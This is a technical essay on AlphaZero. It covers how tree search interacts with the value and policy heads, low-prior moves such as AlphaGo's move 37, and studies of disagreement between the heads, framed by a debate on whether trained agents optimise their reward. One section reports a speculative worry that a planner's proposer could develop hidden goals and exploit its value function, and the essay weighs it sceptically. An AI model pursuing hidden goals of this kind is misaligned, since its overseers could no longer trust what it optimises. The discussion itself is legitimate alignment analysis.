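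The proof starts with the exploration bonus in the PUCT rule. If the search stopped visiting a move, that move's bonus would keep growing with the square root of its siblings' visits. Search values can't exceed +1, so the bonus would eventually exceed any advantage the other moves had, and the search would return to that move. As the number of simulations grows without limit, so does the number of visits to every position in the tree.

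In a position one move before the end of the game, every move leads to a real result, which AlphaZero uses in place of the value head's output. As the search continues, the share of visits going to inferior moves shrinks towards zero, so the position's average approaches the best available result. The value head scored the position only once, when the search first reached it, and after a million visits that score has a weight of one in a million in the average.

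The same reasoning applies one move earlier, where the positions below now have nearly correct averages, and so on up to the root. In the end, the most-visited move is one with the best possible result, whatever the value head originally estimated.

Each condition is necessary. A prior of exactly zero permanently removes a move from consideration. If the model of the rules is wrong, the search converges on the best move under those wrong rules. MuZero doesn't meet the conditions because it plans with a learned model, so a longer search only finds the best move according to its own predictions.

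### How much search the limit requires

Suppose a game offers *b* moves in each position and lasts *d* moves, counting both players. The full tree has $b^d$ complete lines of play, but proving that a player can win doesn't require examining all of them. The search needs only one good move for that player at each turn, though it must check every reply by the opponent. With the best move ordering, finding the exact value of the starting position takes about $2b^{d/2}$ lines.

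The table applies these formulas to two small invented games and to the usual rough figures for chess and Go. The last column assumes the best possible ordering and a speed of 80,000 positions per second, which is AlphaZero's speed in chess.

| Game | *b* | *d* | All lines | Best case | Time for best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short endgame | 3 | 6 | 729 | about 54 | under a millisecond |
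| Small game | 10 | 10 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 200,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Chess | 35 | 80 | about 10<sup>123</sup> | about 10<sup>62</sup> | over 10<sup>49</sup> years |
| Go | 250 | 150 | about 10<sup>360</sup> | about 10<sup>180</sup> | over 10<sup>167</sup> years |

Recognising positions that arise by more than one order of moves would reduce these numbers, but not nearly enough. A search can reach the limit in a short endgame, but the limit has no practical relevance at the start of a chess game. AlphaZero searches almost five million positions in one minute, which could cover every line of chess only four moves deep, two by each side. It instead searches selectively and looks much further along the lines it favours.

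AlphaZero's selection rule can also take far longer than checking every line. Researchers first showed this for UCT, an older MCTS rule with no policy prior. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) analyzed UCT's regret, the reward lost compared with always making the best choice. In the long run this regret grows only logarithmically with the number of simulations, so UCT does converge, but it can first go through a phase of poor choices whose length is a tower of exponentials.

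*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in these proofs and extended the argument to AlphaZero. Its example is a chain of *D* steps. At each step the agent can continue or leave. With *D* = 20, leaving at once gives a reward of 0.95, leaving one step later gives 0.90, and the reward keeps falling until the last exit gives 0. Continuing to the end gives the highest reward, 1.

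The search sees rewards getting worse the further it goes. Before it can continue past an exit, the exploration bonus for continuing must make up for a value gap of at least 1/*D*. With a 50–50 prior at every step, this leads to

$$m_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{m_d}{cD}\right)^2$$

where $m_d$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the position *d* steps along the chain, and *c* is half the exploration constant. Once the counts are large enough, each step back towards the root roughly squares the number of simulations needed. Over the whole chain the requirement becomes a double exponential:

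$$T \ge 2^{\,2^{\lfloor D-1-2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}}$$

For 20 steps and an exploration constant of 4, the formula gives at least 2<sup>256</sup> simulations, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. Orseau and Munos print 2<sup>2048</sup> for this case, which follows from their formula only if the base-2 logarithm is replaced with natural logarithms. A complete binary tree of the same depth has only about a million endings, which a computer could check one by one in seconds.

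This is a worst case that the researchers built to mislead the search, and the bound doesn't apply to an algorithm that avoids revisiting finished games. The example also leaves out the value head and uses an uninformative prior. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) proposes a different search algorithm and tests it on the same chain. It calls such examples illustrative and warns against drawing general conclusions about which method is better.

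Even so, the chain weakens the comparison between the network and a cache. A value head that predicted the chain's eventual reward of 1 would let the search find the end quickly. Without it, the search would take longer to converge than any agent has. The network therefore determines what the agent does with any realistic amount of search, even if it makes no difference with unlimited search.

### What the search averages at a real budget

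The search value of a move at the root averages the real results *z* from simulations that reached a finished game and the value head's estimates *v* from the rest:

$$Q(s_0,a) = \frac{1}{N(s_0,a)}\left[\;\sum_{\text{finished}} z_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{unfinished}} v_i\right]$$

Values here are from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move. Let *f* be the fraction of simulations that reached a finished game. If the value head overrates the unfinished positions by an average of ε, the search value *Q* is too high by (1 − *f*)ε, compared with correct estimates for the same positions. If ε is 0.3, *Q* is too high by 0.27 when a tenth of the simulations reach the end of the game, and by 0.03 when nine tenths do.

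gwern's limit is the case where *f* approaches 1. Turner's description fits the case where *f* is close to 0, as in the opening of a game of Go. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in self-play, which took about 0.4 seconds, according to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). Spread evenly over the 362 possible moves of an empty board, that would be between four and five simulations per move, with the end of the game well over a hundred moves away.

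The fraction also changes within a game, so one agent can match both descriptions. For example, a value head might overrate any position in which the player still has a queen. If sacrificing the queen forces checkmate three moves later, simulations along that line reach the checkmate and return +1, so the agent gives up the queen. If the sacrifice would win only after forty moves, the value head scores every leaf, and the agent may well keep its queen and miss the win.

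Search can still help in the second position. If the value head correctly evaluates the winning attack ten moves after the sacrifice, the search can reach that position and pass the estimate back to the root without having to reach checkmate. The mistake remains only if the value head repeats it along most of the lines the search explores, and such mistakes are known to persist in some cases even at large search budgets.

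The cache analogy again makes the value head seem more reliable than it is. A cache only returns results the program has already computed, but a value head also estimates positions that no search has examined. A wrong estimate affects the agent's choice until the search averages in enough deeper results to outweigh it.

A defender of gwern's position could reply that limited computing power makes an agent worse at pursuing its goal without giving it a different goal. In online discussions of MuZero-like agents, people have applied this argument to a planner with a handwritten utility function. Such a planner can apply the function directly to any state it predicts, and learned estimates only save time. But AlphaZero's handwritten reward distinguishes only between the results of finished games, so AlphaZero can't use it to rank two unfinished positions.

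The pattern of the value head's errors therefore matters as much as their size. An agent with random errors will look like a weaker player trying to win, but if the errors all favour keeping the queen, it will look like a player with a second goal, even though its only training reward was for winning.

### What playing strength shows

Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055 without lookahead and 5,185 with search, and Turner and gwern can both cite these ratings. The first supports Turner's remark that the network is very good by itself. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144 on the same scale with the help of search.

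The difference of 2,130 points supports gwern's position. Under the standard Elo formula, it means odds of about 200,000 to one in favour of the player with search. No one could play enough games to check that figure, so it isn't reliable as a literal estimate, but search clearly accounts for a great deal of AlphaGo Zero's strength.

The ratings don't show whether the agent optimises the reward, because search makes an agent stronger even when it never reaches a finished game. Comparing the value head's estimates several moves ahead usually leads to a better move than following the prior. Most of the 2,130 points could therefore come from searching on the value head, while Turner's test requires search on the reward itself.

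We also cannot subtract one rating from the other to find how much of the optimisation is due to the network. The policy prior was trained to imitate searches, so some of the strength at 3,055 comes from those searches. In this sense, gwern's description of the network as a store of past searches is accurate.

MCTS programs sacrifice material when ahead, which is good evidence against Turner's example of an agent that has learned to value capturing pieces above winning. However, a value head that accurately predicts wins and losses would produce the same behaviour, because its estimate, like the real reward, doesn't depend on the margin of victory. Older MCTS programs, which played the game out from each leaf to a real result, come closer than AlphaZero to Turner's exception for search on the real reward.

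An agent can also play well overall and still fail to find many solutions. *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* examined AlphaZero on four-in-a-row, a game that psychologists use to study human planning. The program played strongly but failed 93% of the puzzles. An analysis found that it had not learned some important features that people use. Adding a value function based on human play to the program's policy and value outputs improved its puzzle-solving accuracy by 15%.

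If search had already converged on the true game tree, changing the evaluator would have made no difference, so the improvement fits the view that the network's estimates still shaped the agent's choices. The evidence is indirect because the change affected the policy as well as the value. An agent can fail a puzzle because its policy gives the right move too little probability, even when the value head would have scored that move correctly.

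### Byrnes's account of where the goal sits

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work draws on neuroscience, gives a more detailed version of the view that a planning agent pursues its value estimate. His "model-based actor-critic" agents have a learned world model, a planner that proposes actions or plans, a learned value function (the critic) that evaluates them, and a reward function that supplies feedback. Unlike the ordinary actor-critic agents described earlier, these agents use the critic whenever they make a decision.

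When such an agent considers a possible future, it uses its value function to estimate how good that future is. It usually can't use the reward function for this. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, whose search uses the real result only when the game is about to end. For more general agents, his example is a half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope. No programmer could write a reward function that scores such a vague idea, but a learned value function can score it. Byrnes concludes that what the agent is trying to do depends mainly on its value function.

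In this account, the reward changes the agent's value estimates from outside. If a plan turns out badly, the learning algorithm lowers the value assigned to whatever made the plan attractive. The agent doesn't need to pursue the reward for this to work, and it may never represent the reward at all.

Byrnes also describes a range from planning for a reward to acting on a stored estimate. A person might put on their shoes because they picture themselves eating candy ten minutes later, after a trip to the shop. After many such trips, putting on the shoes may seem attractive in itself, even when they don't picture the candy. In AlphaZero, the first case resembles a simulation that reaches the end of the game, and the second resembles the value head's estimate at an early leaf.

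Saying that the value function "differs from the reward" needs some care, and Byrnes accepted a correction on this point. A value function shouldn't equal the reward function. If an agent gets a reward for being high up, then standing at the top of a slide earns a high reward now but has a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. A correct value function for the best possible play satisfies the Bellman equation:

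$$V(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\right]$$

The value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over what might happen after the agent takes the best action. In chess the reward is zero on every move before the last, but an estimated value of +0.40 in the middle of a game can still be correct. Value error is the difference between that estimate and the position's true value.

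Byrnes expects experience to remove most of these errors if the agent keeps learning. If an unfamiliar plan looks better than it is, the agent tries it, gets a lower reward than expected and updates its value function, which makes the same mistake less likely. In his example, even if AlphaZero learned early on that losing a queen is bad, further games would teach it when a queen sacrifice works.

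He makes two exceptions. An agent can't learn from a mistake it can't undo, such as changing its own reward function. It also can't learn about situations it deliberately avoids. Self-play in chess removes the first problem, since every game starts afresh. The second can still arise if the value head underrates a type of position and both sides avoid it, because few games will then provide results from such positions. The random noise that AlphaZero adds to its root priors makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

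A critic of Byrnes objected that some situations differ too much from training for experience to correct the agent. Many goals would fit the same rewards in training but lead to different actions elsewhere, and the reward function may not determine which is right. This objection is serious for an agent acting in the open world, but weaker in board games, where the rules give every finished game a result.

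Correction by experience also stops when training stops. AlphaZero plays matches with fixed weights, so losing a game doesn't change its value head, and only search can compensate for the value head's errors. gwern's statement that the system eventually corrects its estimates combines two processes. Training needs new games and changes the estimates, while search leaves them unchanged and adds evidence from deeper in the tree for one decision at a time.

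### Disagreements about words and about facts

Much of the dispute is about the word "optimises". gwern applies it to the result the algorithm would reach with enough computation. Turner applies it to whatever contributes most to the system's behaviour as it actually runs. Byrnes is concerned with the quantity the agent compares when it chooses between plans. In the opening of a chess game, AlphaZero's search optimises the reward in gwern's sense and its value estimate in Byrnes's sense, and no experiment could show which use of the word is right.

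The word "reward" causes a smaller problem, because Turner lists winning as something AlphaZero might pursue instead of the reinforcement signal. In chess, AlphaZero's program computes the signal by checking the board for the result, and no move can change how it does so. An agent that pursued winning would therefore play identically to one that pursued the signal. Their play could differ only if the agent could interfere with its own scoring.

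Other parts of the dispute are factual. Researchers can count how many simulations end in finished games at different stages of play, to find where the real result has much influence. They can also measure how often training leaves the value head with errors in the same direction. The most direct test would be to give the value head a known bias, such as a bonus for keeping the queen, and then increase the number of simulations without retraining. If gwern's limit matters in practice, the agent should stop protecting its queen at simulation counts that people actually use. If it keeps protecting the queen until the search reaches checkmate, its value estimate determines its play for most of the game.

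## How the policy prior limits what the search considers

AlphaZero could still play bad moves even if its value head rated every position correctly, because the value head has no influence on moves that the search never tries. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* showed that the prior's weight falls roughly as 1/√*N* once the search has visited a move. However, the search may take a long time to first visit a move with a low prior.

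### When a neglected move gets its first visit

Suppose a position has two moves. The neglected move has a prior *P* of 0.0001, and its rival has the rest of the prior and a search value of 0.2. The neglected move has no visits, so its PUCT score is its placeholder value *Q*₀ plus *cP*√*N*, where *N* is the number of simulations so far. All of those simulations went to the rival, whose own bonus has shrunk to about *c*/√*N*. The search tries the neglected move once

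$$Q_0 + c\,P\sqrt{N} \;>\; Q_{\text{rival}} + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}$$

In a long search the last term is tiny, which leaves

$$N \approx \left(\frac{Q_{\text{rival}} - Q_0}{c\,P}\right)^2$$

With *c* = 1.25 and a placeholder of zero, the fraction is 0.2/0.000125, or 1,600, and its square is 2.56 million. The rival's small remaining bonus raises the number of simulations needed to about 2.6 million. AlphaZero would take 32 seconds to run that many in a chess match. A training search has only 800 simulations, so it would have to be more than 3,000 times longer. In a search of 800 simulations, any move with a prior below about 0.7% gets no visits while the rival's value stays at 0.2.

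The initial value assigned to an unvisited move matters as much as its prior. AlphaZero uses 0, the value of a draw, but a designer could instead use −1, the value of a loss, or the value of the competing move. The table shows how many simulations are needed before the move's first visit under each choice.

| Prior | Placeholder −1 | Placeholder 0 | Placeholder +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,400 | 430 | 100 |
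| 0.001 | 920,000 | 28,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 92 million | 2.6 million | 10,000 |

MuZero's values for board games run from 0 to 1, so its placeholder of zero stands for a loss. The rival's +0.2 becomes 0.6 on that scale, and with *c* fixed at 1.25 the first visit would take about 23 million simulations. But MuZero's exploration constant grows during a search, by about 4 over the first million simulations, and this cuts the figure to about 1.25 million. (The calculation leaves out MuZero's further rescaling by the highest and lowest values in the tree.)

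A placeholder of zero also makes the search narrower when the player is ahead than when the player is behind. If the rival's value were −0.1 instead of 0.2, the neglected move's placeholder would be higher than the rival's value, and the search would try the neglected move after about 150 simulations.

A first visit may still come too late to change which move AlphaZero plays. Suppose that after 2.6 million simulations the value head rates the neglected move at +0.6, and every later simulation confirms this. AlphaZero plays the most-visited move, so the neglected move needs another 2.6 million visits to catch up with its rival. AlphaZero can't run 5.2 million simulations in the one minute it has for a chess move, so it would play the rival despite having found a much better move. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes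 a safeguard in AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, whose match version kept searching if the most-visited move was not the one with the highest search value. This safeguard helps only with moves that the search has already tried.

Some later agents limit the search more strictly. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which plans over a small sample of actions when there are too many to list. If an agent drew 20 candidates independently from its prior, an action with a probability of 0.0001 would have about a 1 in 500 chance of being included. If the sample leaves that action out, the search cannot consider it, however many simulations it runs.

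### Replies the search overlooks

The network also supplies a prior for the opponent's moves. If this prior is so low for a strong reply that the search never tries it, the search overestimates the move that allows the reply, even if the value head would have scored the resulting position correctly.

For example, suppose AlphaZero is slightly behind and is choosing between move A, with a search value of −0.2, and move B, at −0.3. A actually loses, because the opponent has a refutation that brings A's value down to −0.8, but the refutation has a prior of only 0.0001. The replies that the search has examined are worth +0.2 to the opponent, so the refutation, like the neglected move above, gets its first visit only after about 2.6 million simulations have passed through the position after A. AlphaZero then still ranks A above B until about half a million more simulations, all through the refutation,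 bring A's average below −0.3.

The danger is smaller when A looks good. If A's search value were +0.3, the known replies would be worth −0.3 to the opponent, so an untried reply with a placeholder of zero would look better than they do. The search would probably try it within the first hundred visits. But with a placeholder of −1, the search would take about 31 million visits to try the same reply.

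These figures are visits to the position where the opponent chooses a move, not simulations from the root. If that position is several moves deep and receives 1% of the simulations, 2.6 million visits to it require about 260 million simulations from the root, which would take nearly an hour at AlphaZero's search speed in chess.

Silver and colleagues argue that averaging over a large subtree helps AlphaZero because errors in the network's evaluations tend to cancel out. Averaging can't correct for an overlooked refutation, because the refutation's value isn't included in the average. The result is then wrong even if the values of all the other replies are correct.

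### AlphaGo's moves 37 and 78

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. Two moves from that match are the best-known examples of a strong program assigning a move a low prior. AlphaGo played one, and Lee played the other.

Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo as using separate policy and value networks. In the version that Silver and colleagues published two months before the match, the policy network that supplied the priors learned from about 30 million positions in human games and predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The value network learned instead from games that a stronger policy network played against itself.

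AlphaGo played worse with priors from the stronger policy network than with priors from the one trained on human games, even though the stronger network won more than 80% of the games between the two. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose from a diverse set of promising moves, whereas the stronger network concentrated on a single best move. If that is right, a prior's breadth can matter more to the search than how well the prior plays alone. For the value network, however, training on the stronger network's games worked better.

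In game 2, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the commentators. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, based on its data. The policy network learned to predict human moves, so this figure is probably close to the move's prior, although AlphaGo adjusted the network's probabilities before using them in the search.

The first-visit formula helps explain how a search could find such a move. Early positions are often close to even, so a low-prior move can get its first visit sooner. If the best alternative were rated at +0.02, a move with a prior of 0.0001 and a placeholder value of zero would get its first visit after about 43,000 simulations, not 2.6 million. This uses the *c* of 1.25 from the earlier examples, and AlphaGo's settings may have given a different number.

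AlphaGo's Move 37 must have scored better than the alternatives to overcome its low prior, but in a long search the margin can be small. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* instead infers that the move must have had a very high search value. In the example, if the low-prior move turned out to be worth +0.05, it would receive every simulation after its first visit and overtake the alternative's visit count at about 87,000 simulations. On AlphaGo's scale, the difference between +0.02 and +0.05 is 1.5 percentage points in the chance of winning.

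The value network may not have overruled the policy network on its own when AlphaGo chose move 37. In the published version, half of each evaluation came from the value network and half from a rollout, in which a small, fast policy played the game out to the end. That policy predicted human moves only 24% of the time, but every rollout ended in a real result. Move 37's search value could have come from either source. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move a creative play that demonstrated the potential of AI. The search contributed by continuing to examine a move that human players would almost never choose.

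Lee's move 78 in game 4 had the same estimated probability as move 37, 1 in 10,000, and led to his only win. AlphaGo had been ahead until then. When AlphaGo was planning its earlier moves, move 78 was a possible reply by Lee, so the search could only find it below the root. Move 37 was easier to find because it was a candidate at the root, where every simulation begins.

This fits the pattern of an overlooked refutation, but the probability alone doesn't prove that AlphaGo never examined the move. The prior on move 78 also can't explain why AlphaGo failed to respond well after Lee played it, because AlphaGo's next search started from the resulting position. Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, later said that the policy network had not guided the program to the right continuation, and that the team had fixed the weakness. The priors on later moves therefore seem to have been part of the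 problem, and the value network may also have misjudged the positions that followed.

### Exploration noise at the root

AlphaZero had no human games to supply a broad prior. During self-play it instead mixes random noise into the prior at the root:

$$P(a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the network's output for the move and $\eta_a$ is the move's share of the noise. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random numbers that add up to one. Its parameter α controls how evenly the noise is spread, and a small α gives most of it to a few moves. Silver and colleagues used 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, with the smallest value for Go because it has the most legal moves.

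We can estimate how much this helps the neglected move with a prior of 0.0001. In a training search of 800 simulations, it needs a prior of about 0.7% to get a visit while its rival stays at 0.2. In a chess position with 35 legal moves, the noise lifts it that far in about 30% of searches. On an empty Go board, with 362 possible moves, the figure is about 3%. (Both estimates assume that the remaining moves take few visits.)

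Even one visit affects training. The cross-entropy loss changes the move's logit in proportion to the difference between its visit share and its prior. If the search never tries the move, the difference is −0.0001, so the logit falls very slightly. One visit in 800 gives a share of 0.00125, so the logit rises by more than ten times as much. A network that fitted its average targets exactly would therefore keep the move's prior at about 0.0004 or higher in the chess example, and about 0.00004 or higher in Go. Without noise, the prior could keep falling towards zero.

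Visiting a good move doesn't guarantee that the search will favour it. If the value head evaluates a sacrifice accurately only several moves later, the first evaluation will be poor and the search may not visit the move again. The noise also applies only at the root. A position that occurs in a self-play game gets noise when it becomes the root of its own search, but the refutation of a move that AlphaZero never plays gets none, because the position after that move doesn't become a root.

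Silver and colleagues list the noise among the training settings. Programs of this kind usually leave it out in matches, where the aim is to find the best move, because it diverts simulations to random moves. The match search then relies on the network's own prior and uses more simulations to make up for the missing noise. In a chess search of 4.8 million simulations, the neglected move would need a prior of only about 0.007% to get a visit while its rival's score stays at 0.2.

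### A proposer with aims of its own

So far we have treated a low prior as an oversight, but one commenter in online discussions of Byrnes's model-based agents raised a more worrying possibility. The commenter argued that much of a very capable agent's intelligence might reside in the proposer, the component that suggests plans for the value function to rate. If a planner with its own goals developed there, it could learn which plans the value function rates highly and suggest ones that also serve those goals. This could happen even if the reward function was right and the value function had learned it accurately. The commenter was unsure how likely this was.

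Byrnes considers it unlikely. He describes the proposer and the value function as parts of one machine, not as separate agents. The programmers would already have built planning into the agent and designed its world model to make predictions. Training such a model would not involve a broad search over programs that might include a complete hidden planner. His main concern is the more ordinary case, in which the planner and the value function work as designed and the agent pursues a harmful goal.

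Another reply is that training ties the two components together. The proposer learns to produce what the value function rates highly, and the value function learns to predict the results of the agent's actions. AlphaZero's training has the same loop. The participant who made this point did not find it reassuring, because either component may fail to reach its training target, and the proposer may end up maximising something else.

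If the search never tries a move, it can't correct the probability the policy prior gives that move. The training loop is therefore weakest where the prior most influences the search. In self-play, noise added to the prior at the root leads the search to try some of the moves it would otherwise miss.

AlphaZero's prior has less scope for manipulation than Byrnes's proposer would have. It outputs only probabilities, and the value head evaluates the board directly, so the prior can't make a bad position look good. It can keep moves from being searched, or influence the choice between moves that the value head rates about equally. To keep a better move from being searched, it would have to give that move a very low probability in search after search, despite the noise.

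AlphaGo is a real example of a proposer and an evaluator with different training goals, since its policy network learned to predict human moves and its value network learned to predict winners. Its search had human blind spots as a result, but there is no sign that the policy network pursued a goal of its own. The policy network also could not have learned what the value network rated highly, because it was trained on human games first, without any signal from the value network. AlphaZero's prior does receive such a signal through the search, but the same signal corrects the prior when it neglects moves that the search finds good. The commenters offer no example of a trained agent whose proposer exploited its value function in this way.

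A restrictive proposer might protect an agent from errors in its value function. In another online exchange, a participant compared two ways of finding an image that a face classifier scores highly. A search over all possible images would find meaningless patterns that fool the classifier. But if an image generator trained on faces produced 10,000 candidates, the participant expected the five highest-scoring ones to still be faces. A critic replied that a proposer is not guaranteed to leave out the harmful plans, and that a better proposer may also get better at finding plans that exploit the value function's mistakes.

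## How often the two heads disagree in trained AlphaZero networks

Direct counts of how often the two heads disagree are hard to find. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues looked for disagreement in three small games in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), but their measure can report disagreement where none exists. For chess, we can work out a minimum from how well each head solves puzzles on its own. In one test, the two heads of an AlphaZero network chose different moves in at least a quarter of the puzzles.

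### Why training allows disagreement

Grupen and colleagues call the disagreement a direct consequence of AlphaZero's loss, which has no term comparing the two heads. But the missing term allows disagreement and does not cause it by itself. If both heads fitted accurate targets perfectly, they would rarely contradict each other even without that term, so we also need to explain why they make different errors.

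The two heads disagree partly because the value head learns from much noisier labels. The policy prior's target is a full distribution over moves, while the value head's target is a single game result, shared by every position in that game. If two positions are both close to even but differ in value by 0.1, and results are always +1 or −1, it takes about 800 games from each position before the difference in their average results is twice its standard error. A network shares what it learns between similar positions, so it doesn't need 800 games from each, but small differences in value are still slow to learn.

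*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* addresses this noise by branching. The program returns to positions where it was uncertain, plays the search's second-choice move instead, and averages the results of the continuations, which gives cleaner labels. Ten variations per game worked best. The method improved sample efficiency by 58.5% on 9×9 Go early in training and by 47.3% on full-size Go late in training. Because branching also takes the program to new positions, the gain can't be credited entirely to the cleaner labels.

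The value head's training labels are also biased, because self-play includes exploratory moves that the finished agent would not make. Suppose a position is winning only if the player finds ten correct moves in a row, and the search gives each of them 95% of its visits. In a match, AlphaZero would find all ten and win. In training, where it samples its moves, it finds all ten in only about 60% of games. If any other move loses, the average label is about +0.2. The prior learns the right move at each step, but the value head may rate the line below a quiet alternative worth +0.4.

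Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, demonstrated this bias in a corridor. At each step the agent can move forward, leave on one side for a reward of 0, or leave on the other side for −1. Reaching the end earns 0.1, so the best policy is always to move forward. But an agent that slips to the bad side with probability *x* at each of eight steps earns

$$0.1\,(1-x)^8 - \left[1 - (1-x)^8\right] = 1.1\,(1-x)^8 - 1$$

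on average, which is negative once *x* exceeds about 1.2%. Even a little exploration makes the best route look worse than leaving at once.

Willemsen and colleagues compared AlphaZero's target, the final result of the game, with three alternatives:

- Soft-Z uses the search value of the current position.
- A0C uses the search value of the position after the most-visited move.
- A0GB follows the most-visited moves down the search tree to a leaf and uses the value there.

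The experiment used a table instead of a network to store the values, so poor generalisation could not have caused any errors. After 40,000 games with 100 simulations per move, only A0GB favoured moving forward from every square. The agent trained on game results had reached square 7 only 14 times, compared with 540 for A0GB.

In Connect Four and Breakthrough, a simple game of racing pawns, all three alternatives learned faster than AlphaZero's target and produced stronger players. The three alternatives performed similarly, although A0GB removes the most exploration bias. Willemsen and colleagues suggest that noise may matter more than bias in these games, or that limited tuning hid the differences.

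The value head gets no labels for positions that never occur in self-play. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) cites earlier work showing that self-play provides weak training for important positions deep in the game when it always starts from the opening position. In the paper's Connect Four tests, AlphaZero's moves matched a perfect solver's 78.5% of the time in self-play games, but only 58.9% of the time in positions reached by random moves. The second figure comes from just 56 positions, and random positions may also be harder.

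Kong and colleagues also found that the value loss kept spiking throughout training. Their remedy was an extra loss that trains the policy head on the solver's moves, which raised the two Connect Four figures to 84.9% and 76.8%. Because the value targets were unchanged, only the policy head was trained directly on the perfect solver's output. This could make the two heads disagree more, but they did not compare the heads.

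### Three solved games

Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe, and Connect Four. All three games are solved, so the true value of a position is available for comparison. The networks were small, with two to four residual blocks of width 128. The search used 25 simulations per move for the two tic-tac-toe games and 50 for Connect Four.

Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand legal positions, and Grupen and colleagues checked the value head on all of them. With search, AlphaZero quickly learned to play perfectly, but its value head was still badly wrong in some positions, mostly ones it had seen rarely or never in training.

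The study measured value error as the squared difference from the true value, so it ranges from 0 to 4. An error above 1 means the head rated a won position as losing or a lost one as winning, because the error for a drawn position can't exceed 1. An error above 3 means the head was also confident in its wrong rating. We can infer from the study's comparison of AlphaZero with an improved version that AlphaZero made such confident mistakes in about 4% of legal positions.

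In some positions, the policy prior's top move was the winning one, but the value head predicted a loss. Grupen and colleagues present these as contradictions, but the value head's prediction for the current position doesn't show how it would rank the available moves. If it underrated every position by the same amount, it could predict a loss in a won position and still rank the winning move first.

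To compare the heads over moves, they built a policy from the value head by looking one move ahead:

$$\pi_v(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}}$$

Here $s_a$ is the position after move *a*, and we should read *v* from the viewpoint of the player making the move. They then scored the gap between the search's visit distribution, $\pi_p$, and this policy by the KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_p \,\|\, \pi_v) = \sum_a \pi_p(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_p(a \mid s)}{\pi_v(a \mid s)}$$

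The larger games have too many positions to check one by one, so Grupen and colleagues ran the usual search but forced AlphaZero to play the move with the fewest visits. This led to positions that training had probably neglected. They played 100,000 matches this way in each of the larger games and collected the endgame positions where the value error was above 1.

| Game | Positions collected | Value error | KL score |
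|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.41 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 0.975 |

An average squared error of 2.63 corresponds to an error of about 1.6 on a scale from −1 to +1. The averages had to be above 1 because the researchers kept only positions with squared errors above 1. They therefore show the size of these errors but not their frequency. To calculate the frequency from the number of positions collected, we would also need to know how many endgame positions occurred in the games.

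In 4×4 tic-tac-toe, three separately trained networks all made large errors in the positions collected, so the errors probably don't come from one unlucky training run. The value head seems to get the same kinds of position wrong in each network.

### VIS and VISA

Grupen and colleagues proposed two changes to training. The first is Value-Informed Selection (VIS), in which the agent randomly uses either the usual visit distribution or the one-step value policy $\pi_v$ to select each move. The value head therefore sometimes determines the move directly, and its mistakes lead to game results that it can learn from.

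The second, Value-Informed Symmetric Augmentation (VISA), uses the symmetry of the board. For each position, it creates copies by rotating the board, reflecting it, or swapping the players' pieces. The true value of each copy follows from the original's. VISA adds to the training data the copy whose estimated value differs most from the estimate for the original, since a large difference suggests that the value head is unreliable there.

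In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the combination (VISA-VIS) reduced confident mistakes to 0.6% of positions and lowered Grupen and colleagues' measure of average value generalisation error from 1.44 to 0.64. The starting error was worse than that of a head that always predicted a draw, whose squared error would never exceed 1. VIS halved the KL score.

On the positions collected in 4×4 tic-tac-toe, VISA-VIS cut the value error from 2.63 to 1.20 and the KL score from 1.41 to 0.327. In Connect Four, the value error fell from 2.36 to 1.29 and the KL score from 0.975 to 0.425. The agents learned at least as quickly as before.

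These comparisons are probably biased in favor of VISA-VIS, because the researchers tested it on positions they had chosen because AlphaZero made errors on them. Another ordinary AlphaZero network might also have done somewhat better on these positions than the networks used to select them. The tic-tac-toe results don't have this bias because they cover every legal position.

### Heads that agree can still score badly

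The KL score has a more basic flaw. The value head's output lies between −1 and +1, so the one-step value policy can never concentrate heavily on one move. Suppose one of nine moves wins and the other eight lose, the value head scores them exactly +1 and −1, and the search puts all its visits on the winning move. The value head and the search agree completely, yet $\pi_v$ gives the winning move only 48%, and the KL score is 0.73.

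The table shows the score when the search puts all its visits on one move and the value head rates no other move higher.

| Legal moves | One wins, the rest lose | One wins, the rest draw | All have the same value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 1.37 | 2.20 |
| 16 | 1.11 | 1.87 | 2.77 |

AlphaZero's averages of 1.41 and 0.975 are within the range that agreeing heads can produce, even for endgame positions with five or six legal moves. The score can also miss a real disagreement. If the search gives two moves 55% and 45% of its visits, and the value head rates them at 0.0 and +0.2, the search and the value head favour different moves, but the score is only 0.02.

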